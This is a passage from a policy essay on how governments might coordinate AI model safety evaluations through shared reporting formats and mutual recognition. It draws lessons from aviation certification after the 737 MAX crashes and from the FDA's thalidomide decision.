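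These exercises have made tests more consistent, but not access or consequences. The testers used models that were already public, so no company had to trust ten governments with an unreleased product. Membership of the network also didn't protect Britain in September, when another member asked companies to withhold their models from Britain. The network could adopt a modest rule against this, requiring a member that wants the first look to say so openly and give a date when it will finish. The rule would be a small burden on Washington if its reviews do end within 30 days.

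### Shared standards

Governments could agree on how to report a test without agreeing on the test itself. Each report would list which version of the model the evaluators used, whether its safeguards were on, what tools it had, how much computation it could use and how many times they tried. A British reader could then tell whether an American score was low because the model was weak or because the testers gave it only an hour. Institutes would keep their own questions, so they would be less likely to all miss the same flaw.

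This fits the World Internet Conference's recommendation that countries coordinate verification as well as tests, so that anyone can compare a developer's safety commitments with its actions and follow them over time. The conference is based in China, but the contributors to its report include the British Standards Institution as well as Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei. One of its three leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University, also chairs the scientific panel that advises on the EU's AI Act. A few people evidently work with both Chinese and Western institutions, which makes a common format for test reports more plausible than diplomatic relations suggest.

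The EU has a particular interest in a reporting format that others can check. Its most demanding rules rest on what developers declare about themselves, according to an open letter to European leaders that Uuk summarised. The signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. If CAISI and AISI reported in a common format, the Commission could compare what a company tells it with what American or British testers found. At the moment it can do this only for results that the testers publish.

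Common thresholds for action would be harder to agree on. Britain might consider a model that helps novices with virology too dangerous to release, while the United States might think the medical benefits justify the risk. A shared report would at least show that they disagreed about how much risk to accept rather than about the facts.

### Mutual recognition in aviation and medicines

Aviation has relied on mutual recognition since the Chicago Convention of 1944. A country must accept another's certificate that an aircraft is airworthy if the certificate meets minimum international standards. Without this, an airline would need a separate inspection for every country on its route.

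The Boeing 737 MAX showed how recognition of another country's certification can fail. Regulators around the world had largely relied on the American certification of the aircraft, and the American regulator had delegated much of the work to Boeing. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019 and the EU followed the next day, both before the United States. The European regulator then did its own review and cleared the aircraft about ten weeks after the American regulator did. Recognition had spread one regulator's mistake to other countries, and those that had kept the ability to assess the aircraft themselves were able to correct it.

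Medicines regulators recognise less of each other's work. The EU and the United States accept each other's inspections of medicine factories, but each decides for itself which drugs to approve. They signed the inspection agreement in 1998 but didn't begin applying it until 2017, after auditing each other's inspectorates, and extended it to human medicines from every EU country only in July 2019. Britain's regulator still makes its own decisions, but since January 2024 it has been able to use a trusted foreign regulator's approval to reach them faster, in as little as 60 days.

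The factory agreement is the better precedent for AI. A government could accept another's finding that a model completed a network attack in six of ten attempts, and still decide for itself what to do. It would need to know that the foreign testers had the same version of the model that its own citizens would use, and to trust that politicians hadn't changed the result. AISI's published tests come fairly close to this standard, but unpublished American evaluations don't, however good they are, because a foreign government can't check them.

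A certified aircraft stays much the same for years, while a developer can retrain an AI model or weaken its filters within hours. One country's recognition of another's test results would therefore have to lapse when a model changed substantially, and the developer would have to tell every country that had relied on the old result.

Full recognition would reduce three reviews to one, and in the earlier example it would raise the chance of missing a flaw from 6.4% to 40%. As a compromise, one government could run a full 30-day review while two others ran short checks. If each short check had an independent 30% chance of catching the flaw, the chance of missing it would be 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 20%. That is half the risk under full recognition, with no added time, and the two smaller institutes would need far fewer staff than they would for full reviews.

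### Why some divergence is useful

In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in West Germany and Britain, because she thought the evidence for its safety was too weak. The drug turned out to cause severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. If the United States had been bound to recognise the West German decision, many more American babies would have been affected. Kelsey's refusal also gave other countries a reason to re-examine the drug.

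A second opinion is especially valuable when the first tester is under pressure. An American institute may find it hard to criticise a company that the White House favours, as may a Chinese agency assessing a national champion. A foreign tester usually has different biases, so Britain's access to American models matters to Americans too, particularly while CAISI publishes so little about those models.

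Countries also want different things from a regime. China's filing rules exist partly to control political speech, and no democracy should want its own tests to match them. Europeans may care more about discrimination, and a country with old hospital computers may care more about ransomware. A single test covering all of these concerns would be long, slow and political.

Differences between national rules on dangerous consequences are harder to defend, at least for open-weight models, because weights published in one permissive country can spread to the others even if they forbid publication. By contrast, a country that delays an ordinary closed product protects its own users in the meantime and does little harm to anyone else. Countries could therefore keep different tests and release dates while agreeing on a short list of test results that should stop anyone from publishing a model's weights.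 The United States, Britain, the EU and China have not agreed on such a list, and the secret American threshold would make one harder to write.
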